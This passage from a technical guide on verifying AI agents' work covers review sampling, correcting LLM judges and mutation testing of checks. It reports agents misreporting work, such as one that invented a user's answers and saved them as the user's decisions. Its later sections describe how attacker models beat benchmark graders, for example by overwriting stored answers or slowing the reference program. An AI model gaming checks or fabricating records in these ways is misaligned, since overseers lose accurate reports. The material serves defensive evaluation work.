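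These rates come from a judge's verdicts. People checked the verdicts mainly by reading cases the judge had flagged as severe, which is more likely to reveal false alarms than missed cases.

### How many cases to review

If 1.8% of sessions contain severe misreporting, someone who reads 20 of them has only a 30% chance of seeing a case. As with property-based tests, the chance that n random cases include a defect is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of defective work. For a 95% chance, n must be at least

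ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Defect rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including a defect |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures assume a very large body of work. In a queue of 200, each case a reviewer reads leaves fewer that could contain an unseen defect. If four of the 200 decisions are wrong (2%), reviewers need to read 105 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If two are wrong (1%), they need to read 155.

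The same formula shows how much a clean sample rules out. Suppose reviewers read n cases and find nothing wrong. Let p be the highest defect rate that would produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Luo and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which also works when the sample contains defects. If p̂ is the share of defects in the sample and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

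[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With no defects, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²).

| Cases reviewed, all sound | 3/n | Exact bound | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

A clean sample of 50 is therefore compatible with a defect rate of 6% or 7%, depending on the method. The Wilson limit is higher mainly because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. The textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is useless here because it has zero width when the sample has no defects. If ten decisions in a queue of 200 were wrong, a sample of 50 would still be clean about 5% of the time.

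These bounds all assume that the reviewer recognises every defect in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half of them, finding no defects in a sample of 50 is still consistent with a defect rate of nearly 12%.

### Which cases to review

A simple random sample gives every case the same chance of selection. A stratified sample divides the cases into groups, such as grants and refusals, and draws at random from each, so no group is left out by chance. A risk-weighted sample takes more cases from the groups where mistakes are more likely or more serious.

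Suppose 20 of the 200 refund requests are risky, because they involve large sums or arrived close to the deadline. The agent gets six of these and two of the other 180 wrong, so its true error rate is 4%. Reviewers can read 50 cases.

| Design | Risky cases read | Other cases read | Wrong decisions found, on average | Average share wrong in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 5 | About 45 | 2 | 4% |
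| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 5 | 45 | 2 | 4% |
| Risk-weighted | 20 | 30 | 6.3 | 12.7% |

The risk-weighted sample finds about three times as many mistakes, but its raw error rate is three times too high. To estimate the total, the company multiplies the share wrong in each group's sample by the size of the group and adds the results. Each risky case counts once because reviewers read them all, while each of the 30 other cases they read stands for six. If the reviewers find six mistakes among the risky cases and one among the others, the estimate is 6 + 6 = 12 wrong decisions, or 6%. If they find none among the others, it is 3%. Over many samples, the estimates average the correct 4%.

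Even the group of cases considered safest needs some chance of being selected for review. A company that reviews only large refunds learns nothing about small ones, and it may be wrong about which refunds are risky.

The agent must not be able to predict which requests reviewers will read. If they always read the first 50, an agent can decide those carefully and refuse the rest. As with other shortcuts, this can happen without the agent planning it. An error-free sample would then provide no evidence about the other 150 requests, because the formulas are valid only if selection is unrelated to whether a decision is right.

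The company should also draw the sample after the agent has finished and can no longer change its records. If it draws earlier, the agent may find the list in a shared folder or notice which files a reviewer has opened. The agent's notes should not influence the draw. Checking the cases that the agent marked "uncertain" is a useful extra search, but if it were the only method, the agent would decide what people see. The company can identify risky cases from its order records instead.

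### Correcting a judge with human labels

A random sample can also correct a language model's verdicts on work that nobody reads. Raw verdicts give a biased pass rate, and the direction of the bias depends on the quality of the work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. This judge overstates the share of good answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is higher.

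Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare two corrections. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample from its pass rate on everything else:

corrected share = judge's pass rate on unlabelled work − (judge's pass rate − people's pass rate, on labelled work)

Suppose the refund agent writes 2,000 refusal letters in a month and the judge scores them all. Reviewers label a random 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts.

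| | People pass the letter | People fail the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes it** | 156 | 20 |
| **Judge fails it** | 4 | 20 |

The judge passed 176 of the 200 letters (88%) and people passed 160 (80%), so the judge's pass rate was 8 points too high. If it passed 90% of the other 1,800, subtracting those 8 points gives a corrected estimate of 82%, with a 95% interval of about 5 points either way.

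The human labels alone would have given 80%, plus or minus 5.5 points. The judge's 1,800 extra verdicts improved the precision only slightly because this judge accepts half of the bad letters, and a better judge would improve it more.

The other correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, uses the judge's false-accept rate α and false-reject rate β:

corrected share = (judge's pass rate − α) ÷ (1 − α − β)

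Here α is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, and β is 4 ÷ 160, or 2.5%. The result is 0.40 ÷ 0.475, or 84%, with an interval of about 7 points either way. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the share of bad work in the labelled set differs from the share in the rest, provided α and β stay the same. A company can therefore label extra bad letters to measure α more precisely.

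Prediction-powered inference requires people to review a random sample of letters. Companies often have people read only the letters the judge rejected. This shows how many good letters the judge rejected but misses every bad letter it passed.

The labels may also stop being valid when the company changes its agent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured 1 − α − β, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using one model's labels to correct both models' scores made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. A company that switches models should therefore label a new sample.

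The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that compared systems by raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly. Arawjo's software applies a correction and reports no statistics if there are fewer than 15 human labels.

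### When people approve without looking

A reviewer who approves a summary without reading it passes empty work as easily as any program does. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the AI patches studied. Some of the merged patches introduced security scanner warnings that nobody visibly discussed. We can't tell from the record whether maintainers considered these warnings silently or never looked at them.

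Refusals can be just as uninformative. Maintainers closed most of the patches in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) without any comment or review. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) likewise found that most rejected security patches had received no feedback or had expired. A company that used such refusals as human labels would be correcting its judge with guesses about why the patches were rejected.

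Requiring reviewers to write a reason for every verdict, including passes, makes it harder for them to approve work they haven't read. For a refund, the reviewer should name the policy clause, the deciding fact and the record that contains it. A reason like "looks fine" isn't enough. A program can check that the record exists.

Many reviewers already want more than a passing test. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept tested changes without further explanation. For changes that reorganise code without altering what it does, 146 were less willing to accept the AI's version than a human's, and 21 were more willing. But an explanation written by the agent is a self-attested check.

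*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a session in which an agent had to interview a user and record the user's decisions. The interview tool was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer for each and saved these answers as the user's decisions. Someone who read only the resulting file would have seen a complete and plausible document, but the record of tool calls showed that the user had never answered.

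Reviewers should therefore check what the agent did by reading logs that it can't edit. Luo and colleagues found an agent that claimed an article stated a fact "directly", although the page it had fetched contained only part of the introduction. Omissions take longer to find. Transluce's judge had to go through the whole session to notice that an agent had never started a required review.

A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of wrong decisions, only 4% get past both. But if both learned the refund rules from the same outdated training sheet, they can agree on every case and still miss every wrong decision that the old rules would have allowed.

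Agreement can also be high simply because most cases get the same label. Two of the researchers in the audit of unearned passes labelled 39 runs separately and agreed on 34, or 87%. Because both gave most runs the same label, they would have agreed on about 83% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25. The same person was stricter in every disagreement. When the two used three categories, they agreed on 31 runs. The model judges gave the same labels as they did on all 31, but those were probably the easier runs.

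Reviewers should not see each other's verdicts or the agent's decision. They should see only the request, the order record and the policy, so that they have to decide the case themselves. A reviewer who sees "refused under clause 6" will tend to look for reasons why clause 6 applies. The company should also choose reviewers with different backgrounds, such as a refund clerk and someone who helped write the policy.

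Planted defects show whether reviewers are paying attention. The company adds a few cases with decisions it knows are wrong, in the same format as the others. A reviewer who approves everything unread will miss all of them, and the company will find out without waiting for a customer to complain.

### A sampling plan for the refund queue

At five minutes a case, 50 reviews take about four hours. The company could spend them like this each day:

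1. When the agent finishes, copy its decisions, letters, payment instructions and action log to a place that it can't change. Hold the day's payments until the review is over.
2. Take the list of 200 request numbers copied before the agent started. Use the order records to mark the 20 riskiest, then divide the rest by the agent's decision. On a day when the agent decides everything correctly, this might leave 108 ordinary grants and 72 ordinary refusals.
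3. Generate new random numbers. Select all 20 risky requests, 15 ordinary grants and 15 ordinary refusals. If a group has fewer than 15, take them all. Count any request without a decision as wrong.
4. Add two planted cases and leave them out of the error estimate.
5. Have a reviewer decide each case without seeing the agent's decision and write down the reason. Only then does the reviewer open the agent's decision, its letter and its log. For a refusal, the reviewer also says whether a customer would understand the letter.
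6. Give ten of the cases to another reviewer, who also works blind. If the two disagree because the policy is unclear, send the case to whoever is responsible for the policy and don't count it against the agent.
7. After any wrong decision, find the cause and search the whole queue for others like it. If two or more of the 30 ordinary cases are wrong, stop the agent.

The stopping rule allows for an occasional mistake. It stops the agent on about 4% of days if the agent decides 1% of ordinary cases wrongly, and on about 82% of days if the agent decides 10% wrongly.

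An agent that never opens the queue now fails, because the sample comes from the company's list, not from the agent's decisions. An agent that refuses everything also fails, because more than half of its refusals are wrong and the sample will almost certainly include several of the wrong ones.

The agent that follows last year's policy is harder to catch. Suppose it pays every valid claim but also grants ten ordinary requests that the current policy does not allow. There is about a 76% chance that the 15 grants in the sample include at least one of these ten. If the next day's queue is similar, the chance of catching the fault by then rises to 94%.

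One clean day is weak evidence of a low error rate, because 15 correct grants are compatible with an error rate of 18%. After ten clean days, the reviewers have read 150 ordinary grants, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate for that group is below 2%. The company can combine the days only if the agent, its instructions and the policy have stayed the same, so it has to start counting again after any change.

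## Measuring checks with deliberately defective work

A sample of real refund decisions shows how well the agent is working, but much less about how well the checks work. The sample may contain few defective decisions, and nobody knows in advance which ones they are. The company can measure the checks more directly by submitting work with known faults. MutDafny did this with altered programs, called mutants, to find weak specifications, and the same method works on a ledger, a contract or a day's refund decisions.

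An empty submission is a sensible first test because it takes almost no effort to make. The next tests are work with form but no content, and plausible work that satisfies the literal request but defeats its purpose.

### Submitting nothing

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, includes reporting how a trivial agent scores. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that returned empty replies passed 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty replies passed on tasks where the right response is to refuse the request. Such tasks made up 6% of the retail tasks. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a language-model judge accepted an empty reply wherever the expected answer was "N/A".

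It is just as easy to test a check with an agent that returns everything. A few τ-bench tasks searched the reply for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that printed the whole database would have passed them.

A good check gives an empty submission no credit. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of errands across simulated services such as email and payments. A do-nothing agent that used no tools and sent one fixed, uninformative reply passed 0 of 397 tasks. None of the five similar benchmarks the paper examined reported a trivial agent's score.

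Passing this test rules out only the crudest fault. People who reviewed a sample of MultiVerse's automated verdicts considered 38 final replies wrong, and one of its judges had passed 6 of them. An attempt in MultiVerse succeeds only if it passes every check that applies to it, so other checks caught many of the judges' mistakes. Judges' errors still caused 6 of the 200 attempts reviewed to count as successes when they should have counted as failures.

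The company should test "nothing" as a missing file, an empty file, a file of blank spaces and a file that no program can read. It should also record "no verdict" separately from a pass or a failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 24 checks that wrongly reported that they could not run. These checks did so for 84 of 233 mutants. The false-accept rate looked perfect because it excluded those 84, which were the hardest cases.

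### Hollow and plausible work

Hollow mutants include a data file with every field present but blank, a document with all its headings and no text, and a program whose functions do nothing. They reveal weak checks that an empty submission can't, such as a check that looks only for headings.

Near-misses are harder to catch, but a program can still generate them. To test the checks of existing benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues created near-misses by removing one added line from a correct patch, leaving out the last change an agent had made to a database, stopping a correct script partway through, or corrupting one of the script's output files.

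Past bugs are another source of defective work. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* describes a company that restored old bugs in its own product, then ran AI-written tests on versions with and without each bug. A useful test passes on the repaired version and fails on the broken one. For one requirement, two sets of tests looked professional and passed on the repaired version, but only one detected the bug. The trial covered only two requirements, too few to tell how common this is. Undoing the old fix made no visible difference for about half of the bugs the company considered, so a mutant needs checking before use.

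The last kind of mutant takes some understanding of the task to write. Bhardwaj and colleagues give several examples:

- The task is to remove a password from a program. The mutant splits the password into two pieces that the program joins together again.
- The task is to specify an exact version of each software package. The mutant names a version that nobody ever released.
- The task is to provide a test for every part of a program. The mutant supplies a test that uses none of the program and asserts nothing.

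### Who writes the mutants, and who labels them

People who test their own check tend to think of the faults they had in mind when they wrote it, so the mutants should come from someone who has not seen the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to enforce this with software. The programs that make their mechanical mutants may not load a check, read its code, treat a task differently because of its name, or run another program. An automatic test blocks any new version that breaks these rules. When a language model writes the mutants, the researchers store a fingerprint of exactly what it saw, so that any later attempt to add the check to its instructions would be detected.

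These rules can't make people forget what they already know. The same project produced the tasks, the checks and the programs that make the mutants, and its members developed some of those programs while repairing the checks.

Each mutant also needs to be labeled sound or defective before the check runs, based only on the requirement and the change made to the work. Software testers often discard "equivalent" mutants, which behave exactly like the original, but it is a mistake to identify them by the check's own verdict, because any check, however bad, would then appear to accept no defective mutants. For example, if a check accepts 14 of 60 defective mutants and the tester removes those 14 on the assumption that they are harmless, the result becomes 0 accepted out of 46.

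Labels can still be wrong. One language model changed the quantity on an invoice from 50 to 50.0 and labeled the result as a mismatch with the invoice's supporting records. The two numbers are equal, so the check was right to accept the invoice. If the researchers had trusted the label, they would have changed a correct check so that it rejected valid invoices.

When a label and a verdict disagree, a person should decide which is right by rereading the requirement. A person should also review some of the mutants that the check rejected. Removing mislabelled mutants only from the accepted group can lower the measured false-accept rate but never raise it. It also hides false rejects, because sound work that is labelled defective and then rejected looks like a correct rejection.

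### Sound work that looks different

The test set must also contain sound work to measure false rejects. One correct example isn't enough, because a check might accept only that example.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of this kind for 222 agent tasks, with 3,427 defective cases and 1,566 sound ones. The sound cases are a reference solution for each task and 1,344 valid variants, which differ from the reference in presentation, method or the route the agent took.

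The researchers then asked 19 language models to write checks for the tasks. Every model's checks were better at rejecting defective work than at accepting sound work. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, and its checks rejected 94.6% of defective work but accepted only 67.4% of sound work. Across all models, the share of sound work accepted ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%. Most of the false rejections the researchers analysed came from checks that rejected every case for their task.

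On tasks that alter the state of a system, checks by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but they accepted only 23.0% of the sound work. These checks would have looked excellent if they had been tested only on the attacks.

In one example, an agent had to apply for a credit card for a customer and record why an old account was closing. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of permitted actions, but left out a harmless query about the customer's past disputes. All nine sound solutions used that query, so the check rejected them all. The model had tested the check on its own solution, which didn't use the query, but submitted the check before even that solution had passed.

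People may also fail to notice when their checks are too strict. Before they had any mutants, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faults by reading their checks and trying inputs by hand. The documentation already mentioned three of the four false accepts but neither of the two false rejects. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but a plausible explanation is that authors often know which faults their checks miss, whereas they usually never imagined the valid documents their checks reject.

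The test set also needs testing. Yin and colleagues try theirs on three useless checks: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. The set must include defective cases to expose the first, sound cases to expose the second and valid variants to expose the third. The researchers also alter one condition in the real check and require at least one verdict to change. If no verdict changes, the test set would not reveal the loss of that condition.

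After this audit, they dropped 45 of their 267 tasks because the benchmarks' own checks were faulty. In 35 of those, all from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, the check counted skipped tests as passed.

### Forty-seven faults in checks already in use

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied mutation to their own catalogue of 69 legal, financial, clinical and software tasks. The checks had passed review and shipped, and the supplied agent was completing every task. The researchers took work that each check had accepted and made defective mutants by mechanically replacing it with an empty file, blank spaces or filler text. They also made sound variants through edits that preserved the work's meaning.

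The first results covered only 34 tasks because the testing program could run just one type of check. It silently skipped the others, recording neither a pass nor a failure. After the researchers fixed this, the tests covered 57 tasks. The skipped checks had included the one that accepted an empty ledger.

In all, the researchers found 47 faults:

| Fault | Number |
|---|---|
| The check accepted defective work | 20 |
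| The check still accepted defective work after a partial repair | 14 |
| The check reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
| The check refused sound work | 2 |

The total is the number of faults, so a check that needed a second repair may be counted more than once. After the repairs, the checks accepted none of the 171 defective mutants and rejected none of the 62 sound variants.

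Agents running on five language models then wrote 38 subtler mutants. Each agent saw a task's instructions, its description and an accepted piece of work, but not the check. It had to satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its intention. These mutants exposed 16 faults in the checks. Four concerned the task that required a test for every part of a program. The mechanical edits could not cover that task because they changed one file at a time, and the requirement concerned the relation between two files. In three other tasks, the agents deleted the item that needed repair. After the researchers fixed the 16 faults, the checks rejected all 38 mutants.

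### New mutants against the same checks

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers scored the repaired checks on the same mutants they had used to find the faults. To find out what the checks still missed, they made a new family of hollow mutants and recorded the results before repairing anything.

| | Original mechanical mutants | New mutants, same checks |
|---|---|---|
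| Defective work accepted | 0 of 171 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| 95% interval for the false-accept rate | 0% to 2.2% | 14.4% to 35.4% |
| Sound work refused | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |

The two Wilson intervals are far apart, so chance can't explain the difference. Each interval accounts for the uncertainty from testing a limited number of mutants, but not for leaving out other kinds of mutant. Testing another thousand empty files would have narrowed the first interval without revealing any of these faults.

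Eleven of the 14 false accepts came from rules about every item in a collection that the mutant had emptied. The other three came from the heading checks that the developers overlooked when they repaired the runbook check.

The first count was worse, with 21 false accepts among 67 mutants. The researchers compared all 21 with the stated requirements and found that seven had been wrongly labeled defective, because removing content makes work defective only if the requirement depends on that content. One task forbade tests from waiting for a fixed length of time. Emptying the tests removed the waits, so the hollow version met the requirement. Another task required programmers to declare what type of data each function takes and returns, and the edit had left those declarations in place.

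Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that a zero on mutants that have already guided repairs shows "exhaustion and not quality", meaning that the test set has run out of faults it can find. The 23.3% applies to one project's checks and one family of edits, and the project measured itself, so it is not a general error rate for checks on agents. The contrast between the two columns is the strongest evidence, because the checks did not change.

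Both kinds of mutant alter the agent's work, so neither can expose a self-attested check whose fault lies in the software that reads the work. The researchers learned of three such faults only when two outside AI agents audited the software.

### From error rates to accepted work

If a company receives S sound attempts and D defective ones, the defective share of what it accepts is

αD ÷ (αD + (1 − β)S)

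Suppose 300 of 1,000 attempts are sound and the check never rejects sound work. At a false-accept rate of 5%, the check accepts 35 of the 700 defective attempts along with the 300 sound ones. So 35 of the 335 accepted attempts, or about 10%, are defective.

The 5% false-accept rate depends on which mistakes the agent makes. The check might catch every kind of defect except one, which accounts for 5% of the agent's ordinary failures. If training or feedback rewards passing the check, the agent may learn to fail in that way more often. If half of its failures were of that kind, the false-accept rate would be 50%, even though the check hadn't changed. The check would then accept 350 defective attempts, and 54% of the accepted work would be defective.

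Retries have a similar effect without any learning. If each defective attempt independently has probability α of passing, the chance that at least one of m attempts passes is

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

If each defective attempt has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of ten is accepted is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Suppose the 1,000 attempts were first tries at 1,000 tasks, and the agent gets up to ten tries at each task, retrying whenever its work is rejected. If it never produces sound work on the 700 tasks whose first attempts were defective, about 281 of those tasks will end in a false accept.

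| Situation | Defective work accepted | Sound work accepted | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, false-accept rate of 5% | 35 | 300 | 10% |
| One attempt, after the agent learns which defects pass | 350 | 300 | 54% |
| Up to ten independent attempts at 5% each | 281 | 300 | 48% |

The last row is a pessimistic case, because some retries would normally produce sound work. Treating the attempts as independent is also a simplification. A fixed program returns the same result for the same work, so an agent that repeats one mistake gains nothing by retrying. An agent that reads each failure message and changes whatever the check flagged may do better than 40%. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that the false-accept rate rises from one attempt to the next for this reason, but they have not measured it.

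A published error rate should therefore come with the number of attempts allowed. To keep the overall chance of a false accept at 5% over ten independent attempts, the check's false-accept rate must be about 0.5% per attempt. Showing that with 95% confidence would require the check to reject every one of nearly 600 defective mutants, and the mutants would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes.

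### Six mutants for the refund queue

The company first confirms that a correct day's work passes all six criteria. It then makes one change at a time in a copy of the refund system. Each mutant below has a similar but correct variant, to test whether the criterion is too strict.

| Mutant | Criterion that should catch it | Sound variant that should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the decision and letter for one refused request | Coverage | Decide the requests in reverse order |
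| In a queue of invented requests, grant and pay one made the day after the deadline | Clear cases | Grant and pay one made on the last day allowed |
| Pay one granted request twice | Payments | Refund only one of two items, where the customer returned only one |
| Have the agent change the address of a customer who is not in the queue | No other changes | Have a member of staff make the same change during the run |
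| Keep the layout of a refusal letter but replace the clause and the fact with polite generalities | Reasons | Give the same clause and fact in different words |
| Refuse a real request that an expert would grant after studying unclear evidence, and cite a plausible clause | Live decisions | Grant that request with an unusually short note |

Each criterion should run separately, because otherwise another one might reject the mutant and hide a fault in the criterion meant to catch it. It is also useful to rerun the mutant with only that criterion switched off. If another criterion still rejects the mutant every time, the company needs a different mutant to find out whether the first criterion adds anything.

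Reviewers have only a 21% chance of seeing the sixth mutant, because under the daily sampling plan they read 15 of about 73 ordinary refusals. If it gets through, the company can't tell whether the reviewer misjudged the case or never saw it. The company can measure the reviewer's accuracy by using the mutant as one of the plan's planted cases. The chance of catching such an error in a normal day's queue is then 21% multiplied by the share of these cases that the reviewer gets right.

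Six mutants can reveal a broken criterion, but they are too few to establish an error rate. A check that rejected all six could still have a false-accept rate as high as 39%. To estimate the rate, the company can repeat each edit on many different requests and add other kinds of edit, including any that automated attackers discover. If a mutant leads to a repair, the company should keep it in the test set to catch the same fault if it returns, but calculate the false-accept rate only from mutants that played no part in the repairs.

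## Attacking and repairing checks before deployment

Mutants test a check against faults that someone thought of in advance. An agent under pressure to pass keeps trying new things, so the check also needs testing against an attacker that searches for ways to beat it. The attacker is usually a language model instructed to pass without doing the task. The instruction matters because a model without it may behave well when it recognises a test.

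*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. Three models tried to beat the checks without seeing their code, and succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). This figure measures how many checks an attacker can beat, not how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

An overlapping team, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), had earlier counted 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) as beatable in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. Both papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, and both count 238 beatable tasks in one of the benchmarks, SETA. The difference comes from the Terminal-Bench family, where the count rose from 85 to 171, probably because the papers used different methods to count tasks that appear in several benchmarks. The later count is the better one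 to cite.

Closing one gap often leaves others. One SETA task required a virtual display with three screen sizes. The check looked at the names of installed packages, the name of a running process and the text one program printed. It never confirmed that a display existed, and the attackers found three independent ways to pass.

### A loop of three agents

Zhong and colleagues automate the search for such gaps with three agents that take turns:

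1. The attacker gets up to three tries to pass the check without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, the repairer reads the record of the attack and changes the check to refuse it.
3. The solver does the task honestly. The repair stands only if the solver passes.

The attacker then attacks the repaired check. The loop ends when all three attempts fail or the round limit is reached. RubricArmor applies a similar idea to rubrics.

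Each repair changes what the attacker can find next. KernelBench is a benchmark in which an agent writes a program for a graphics processor that must give correct results and run faster than a reference program. On one of its tasks, Zeng and colleagues record five successful attacks in a row, each of which led to a repair:

| What the check left open | Repair |
|---|---|
| The submission could replace the stored correct answers | Accept only the program file from the agent |
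| The submission could read the stored correct answers | Run the submission before those answers exist |
| The submission could change the reference program | Run the submission without permission to touch it |
| Nobody checked the results of the timed runs | Check every timed result |
| Every timed run used the same input | Use a new input for each run |

After the fifth repair, three attacks failed and the loop stopped. The last two gaps would have been hard to see at the start, because the attacker had easier ones to use.

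To test whether the order matters, the researchers tried a simpler method on Terminal-Bench, collecting up to 15 successful attacks on the first version of each check and then repairing it once. Claude Opus 5, allowed to read the repaired checks, succeeded in 83.3% of its attempts, compared with 63.1% against checks from the full loop. The loop also cost about six times as much, so extra computation may explain part of its advantage.

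Both teams let the loop's attacker read the check's code, which makes up for using a weaker model than the ones the check will later face. KernelBench scores speed as the reference program's time divided by the submission's time, but the check never confirmed that the reference ran at its normal speed. An attacker that could read the code slowed the reference down and scored a speedup of 93,862 times. None of the 49 attacks made without the code found this gap. When Zeng and colleagues hid the code from the loop's attacker, the success rate of Opus 5, which could read the code of the finished checks, rose from 63.1% to 91.2%.

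### Keeping the grader away from the agent

Many attacks change something the check depends on, such as a test file or the program that runs the tests, rather than the check's own logic. These attacks work when the check runs in the environment where the agent has been working. In their October study, Zeng and colleagues therefore separate the check from that environment before the loop begins.

A program first runs the reference solution in a throwaway copy of the environment and records which files change. Those files become the list of what an agent may submit. When the agent finishes, the program copies only the listed files into a fresh environment that contains the check. The list starts out broad, and the repairer can narrow it. If the list is too broad, the program copies altered tools along with the work, and if it is too narrow, the program leaves out parts of legitimate work.

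The researchers ran the loop with GPT-5.6 Luna and then had stronger models attack the results. Opus 5 made three attempts of each kind on each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

| Share of attempts that passed | Original check | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, seeing only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack, with a list of published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
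| Attack, able to read the check | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation stopped most of the published exploits, which relied on altering the grader's tools. It did almost nothing against an attacker that could read the check and look for gaps in its logic. The loop narrowed those gaps but left many open, and Opus 5 beat 71.6% of the hardened checks at least once when it could read them, compared with 17.6% when it couldn't.

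The measured model fees were about $1.45 per task, so cost is no reason to skip the exercise. More rounds kept helping against attackers who could read the check, whose success rate fell from 76.8% after two rounds to 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. The success rate of attackers who could not read it barely changed after the fifth round.

The June study by Zhong and colleagues had no such separation, and its results were mixed. On KernelBench, the success rate of attacks based on published exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%, though attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. All eight published Terminal-Bench exploits interfered with the environment where the check ran. The October study shows how much separation matters, since published exploits still worked in 82.0% of Opus 5's attempts when the researchers ran the loop without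 it.

The 0% on KernelBench also doesn't show how well the check resists attackers who can read it. The researchers generated 133 attacks once and scored the same submissions against each version of the check, so no attacker responded to a repair. They argue that this makes no difference because the attackers couldn't see the check or its verdicts, which is fair for attackers of that kind. In the October study, Opus 5 also fell to 0% on 53 KernelBench tasks when it couldn't read the hardened checks, but it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could.

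### Repairs that refuse honest work

A repairer can stop every attack by rejecting every submission. The June loop came close to this on KernelBench, where the researchers had saved money by validating repairs with the reference solution instead of a solver. One repair blocked a standard way of loading custom GPU code. The task's instructions showed that method, but the reference solution didn't use it, so the repair passed validation.

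Before the loop, the check accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and 90% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The final version rejected all the known attacks, but it also rejected every honest attempt from both models.

In the eleventh round, the repairer happened to test the blocked method and allowed it again, but later rounds copied the stricter rule back from a pool of repairs shared across tasks. After the loop ended, the researchers showed the repairer the check and an honest solution that it refused. The repairer relaxed two restrictions, and the check then accepted 98% and 92% of honest attempts while still stopping all the attacks. The headline fall from 62% to 0% includes this extra step.

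A solver model would have caught that fault, but it can't catch every repair that is too strict. The Terminal-Bench loop included a solver, and honest passes still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. One task asked the agent to debug a statistical program. To catch submissions that only pretended to have finished the calculation, the repairer compared the intermediate steps with a reference. This check also rejected honest solutions that had changed the formula for a good reason. A single honest pass shows that a repaired check accepts one valid approach, but it is little evidence that the check accepts others.

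Zeng and colleagues therefore put each repair through three tests. A reviewing model checks whether the repair changes what counts as finishing the task. A program then replays earlier honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a solver attempts the task from scratch without seeing the check or any earlier solution.

The fresh attempt can reveal problems with a repair that the saved solutions don't. In a task to build an image classifier, a repair shortened the list of files that the agent could hand in, and all 11 saved solutions still passed. A fresh solution then failed because it needed a file that the repair had removed from the list. The repairer put the file back on the list and kept its other changes.

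Opus 5's honest pass rate ended at 91.2% with all three tests and 71.2% with none. Dropping only the replay lowered it to 87.6%. Dropping only the fresh attempt made almost no difference on average (91.5%), so the case for fresh attempts rests on examples like the classifier. Some checks still became too strict with all three tests in place. On 155 SETA tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest passes fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

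At the refund desk, someone repairing a check that passed a vague refusal letter might require every letter to give the delivery date. If every parcel arrived last month, replaying that month's letters would not reveal the problem with this rule. Testing it on a new queue that includes a lost parcel would show that it rejects a correct letter, because a lost parcel has no delivery date.

### Looking for failures in work that has passed

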